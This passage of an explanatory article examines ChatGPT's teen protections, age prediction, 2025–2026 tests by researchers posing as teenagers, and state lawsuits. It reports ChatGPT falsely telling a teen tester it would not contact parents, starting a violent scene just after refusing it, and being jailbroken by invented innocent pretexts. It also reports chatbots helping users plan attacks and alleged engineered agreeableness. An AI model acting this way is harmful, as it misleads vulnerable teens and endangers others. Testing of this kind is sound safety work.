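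These controls work only for families that set them up. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. A teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens but then stops sending alerts about that account.

### Estimating age and the teen version

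Age prediction estimates from a user's behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. It is meant to cover teenagers whose parents have taken no action. OpenAI announced its system on 20 January in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses the account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation to that list.

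If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT applies much the same content limits as on a linked account. It is supposed to treat the user as a minor when their age is uncertain. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

On 18 August, OpenAI combined these protections in ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026), a set of instructions, filters and features rather than a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns them on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when age prediction suggests a minor. OpenAI also tightened its rules for how the model should treat minors. The rules now forbid first-person violent role play even when it isn't graphic, and the model shouldn't use romantic language or suggest that it has feelings.

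A teenager therefore gets the content limits without a parent's help, but the alerts still require a linked account. If a teenager gives an adult's birth date and age prediction also classifies them as an adult, they get neither the limits nor the alerts.

### The October 2026 study

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran the most detailed test of the new version and published it on 7 October. Klein (2026) covered the test for Education Week in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*. The institute's researchers had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July, so they could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Their report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it.

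To find out what triggers an alert, the researchers set up more than a dozen new accounts with teenagers' ages and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, two with eating disorders and two who were suicidal or harming themselves. No parent account received an alert, even though the testers talked openly about these problems in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

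The researchers got four alerts in the rest of their testing. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched, on an account that had sent 990 prompts over several weeks. One arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, on an account that had sent 450 prompts, within an hour of the testers raising those topics. The evidence that alerts were slow therefore comes from before the launch, and the main problem afterwards was that alerts usually didn't come at all.

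OpenAI told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and said in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before then. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

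OpenAI's objection is serious because the institute hasn't said how many accounts passed the three-hour mark. If only three or four did, the test is much weaker than "more than a dozen" suggests. The eating-disorder alerts also went live only on 10 September, so no earlier conversation on that subject could have triggered one. But OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts during a crisis had no way of knowing that the alerts weren't working yet.

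The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. Four alerts on two accounts are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. The new accounts were also on the free plan, while at least some of the accounts that produced alerts were paid. A better test would use old and new accounts on the same plan, all linked for at least a day.

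OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the test of age prediction. Testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds, then wrote like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats. They discussed puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. A week of such messages should at least have led to an age check, even if a single mention of being 13 could be a joke or part of a story.

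Fowler (2026), who works at the institute, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger proof of age before giving access. The failure could also mislead parents, since a chatbot that addresses a child as a 13-year-old appears to have the protections for that age turned on.

### What the teen version refused

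ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. It also generally refused to describe methods of self-harm or write extreme diet plans. It was less consistent about violent role play. In one case it refused to act out a scene in which someone threatened to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence. In another it said it would keep a shooting non-graphic and narrated it in the first person, which OpenAI's rules for minors forbid. An opening refusal usually kept the rest of the reply harmless in the small models that Qi and colleagues studied, but it didn't in the self-harm scene.

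When a tester dismissed a reply as "gay", ChatGPT joked along on one account but explained on another why the word could be disrespectful.

The results for users in crisis were mixed. Psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a hotline, a professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one of these in 77% of its replies before the teen version launched and 74% after. It named a hotline less often (33% before, 23% after) but encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult more often (87% before, 94% after). The model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused these shifts.

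The institute didn't test image generation, so its study provides no evidence on sexual deepfakes, the form of abuse that has done the most documented harm in schools. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the institute as a hostile critic but is also a reason to look closely at any favourable rating it gives.

### Earlier tests by researchers posing as teenagers

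In August 2025, before ChatGPT had parental controls, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of the chatbot in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. One asked about self-harm, one about eating disorders and one about drugs and alcohol. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that the researchers used 20 set prompts for each persona and collected 1,200 replies, about 20 per prompt. They judged 638 replies (53%) harmful, including a suicide letter and advice on hiding drunkenness at school.

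Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said the researchers "weren't trying to trick ChatGPT". But they got round its refusals by inventing innocent reasons for their questions. That is a jailbreak under the NIST definition, and the result is more worrying because any 13-year-old could think of it. OpenAI replied that it trained ChatGPT to point people in distress towards professionals or people close to them, and that it was developing better ways to detect distress.

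The 2026 results look better because ChatGPT mostly withheld this kind of help, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts. CCDH also counted harmful replies, while the institute focused on missed referrals and alerts.

CCDH and CNN then tested whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violence. Their investigation, published on 11 March 2026, covered ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes accounts posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning attacks in 18 scenarios. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that there were more than 700 replies in total, and that Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most requests, but only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

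According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site, the chatbots' help included school maps and where to buy weapons near a particular place. School maps are often public, and a new pupil might ask for one. Giving one to a user who has just talked about an attack is dangerous, so a chatbot has to judge the whole conversation. Claude's results suggest that current models can do this. The "eight out of ten" figure is a poor guide to the risk from any one product, because it counts a chatbot that helped occasionally the same as one that helped nearly every time.

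In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found weak age checks and delays before settings took effect, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*. The institute found both problems again almost a year later.

In all these tests, adults wrote what they thought a troubled teenager would write. This is a fair test of whether a safeguard works, but it can't show how often real teenagers need one. OpenAI could answer much of that question from its own records. When the teen version came out, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out that the company hadn't said how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took or how often its systems failed to send one.

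### The eight states' lawsuits

A week after the institute's report, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it and stay longer, endangered children and misled the public about its safety. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports the allegation that ChatGPT helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. The states want product changes, penalties and damages.

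OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It cited its parental controls, break reminders and limits for younger users, some of which the institute had just criticised.

The states are suing under consumer protection law, as Virginia and Oregon later did over Grok, so a court will probably compare what OpenAI told parents with what it provided. The eating-disorder alerts could be awkward for the company, because it announced them more than three weeks before they worked. But OpenAI told parents in 2025 that its safeguards weren't foolproof, and its help page now warns that alerts may miss some concerns. The states' allegations also go well beyond the teen version, and good alerts in late 2026 wouldn't refute a claim about harm in 2024.

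### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, took the simpler approach of barring under-18s from open-ended chat. It announced in October 2025 that the ban would take effect by 25 November, though under-18s could still use characters to make things such as videos and stories. If the ban keeps them out of these chats, the company no longer has to judge whether each reply is suitable for a minor.

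The institute wants OpenAI to do much the same and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) compares a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. It says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. This shows that a ban would take a useful tool away from many teenagers, but the same teenagers may also use ChatGPT for other things.

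Both approaches depend on knowing who is a minor. A ban gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age than a restricted version that still helps with homework, and those who lie successfully get the adult product with no protection. The institute's accounts registered to 19-year-olds suggest that such a lie currently works on ChatGPT for at least a week.

The two products also differ enough to justify different rules. Character.AI was built for long conversations with characters, so removing them takes away little help with schoolwork. ChatGPT is a common study tool, and 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned it in the institute's own survey. OpenAI could keep helping minors with schoolwork while removing the riskier features for them, starting with the violent role play that its rules already forbid.

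### Mistakes about age, and privacy

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so misjudging the age of 1% of them would affect over ten million people. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version gets an email and can correct the error with a selfie. If OpenAI mistakes a teenager for an adult, it notifies the parent only if their accounts are linked, so other families may never find out. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age, as it says it does.

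That policy means more adults have to prove their age. They send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, which OpenAI says deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticised OpenAI for not plainly describing the check as biometrics or facial recognition. Adults who object can stay in the teen version, though that is a poor option for a novelist who writes about violence.

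Alerts to parents involve a similar tradeoff. The institute complains that they omit the time of the conversation, and wants them to include it along with more details. The time would help a parent work out whether the danger was an hour ago or last week, and would reveal almost nothing private. More details are harder to justify, because they can tell adults more than they need to know. In North Carolina, alerts from Gaggle reportedly revealed a student's identity to an unsupportive family.

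### When the parent is the danger

One of the institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. The researchers counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father could have put a real girl in her position in more danger, because he would have learned that she was in distress and had been talking about it.

A teenager in that position has few good options. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Unlinking stops the alerts, but OpenAI then tells the parent, who may demand to know why. ChatGPT may also give the teenager false information about the alerts. On one linked account with alerts on, it told a tester that it wouldn't contact parents. A girl who believed that might describe her father's violence without realising that he could soon receive a message about her. OpenAI should correct this false information first, because teenagers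 can't judge what is safe to say without knowing who might find out.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adults choose someone whom the company can notify about a serious risk of suicide. A similar feature could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, so that a reviewer who saw signs of abuse at home could contact that person instead of the parent. Some teenagers would choose badly, and a reviewer working only from a chat would sometimes misjudge a family. If there was no second adult, the reviewer could contact a child protection agency, although a visit can also make things worse at home if the agency finds nothing.

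Such cases justify changing who gets the alert, but not abandoning alerts. Most parents aren't a danger to their children, and a parent who knows about a crisis can do things a chatbot can't, such as removing a blade from a bedroom or sitting up with a child all night.
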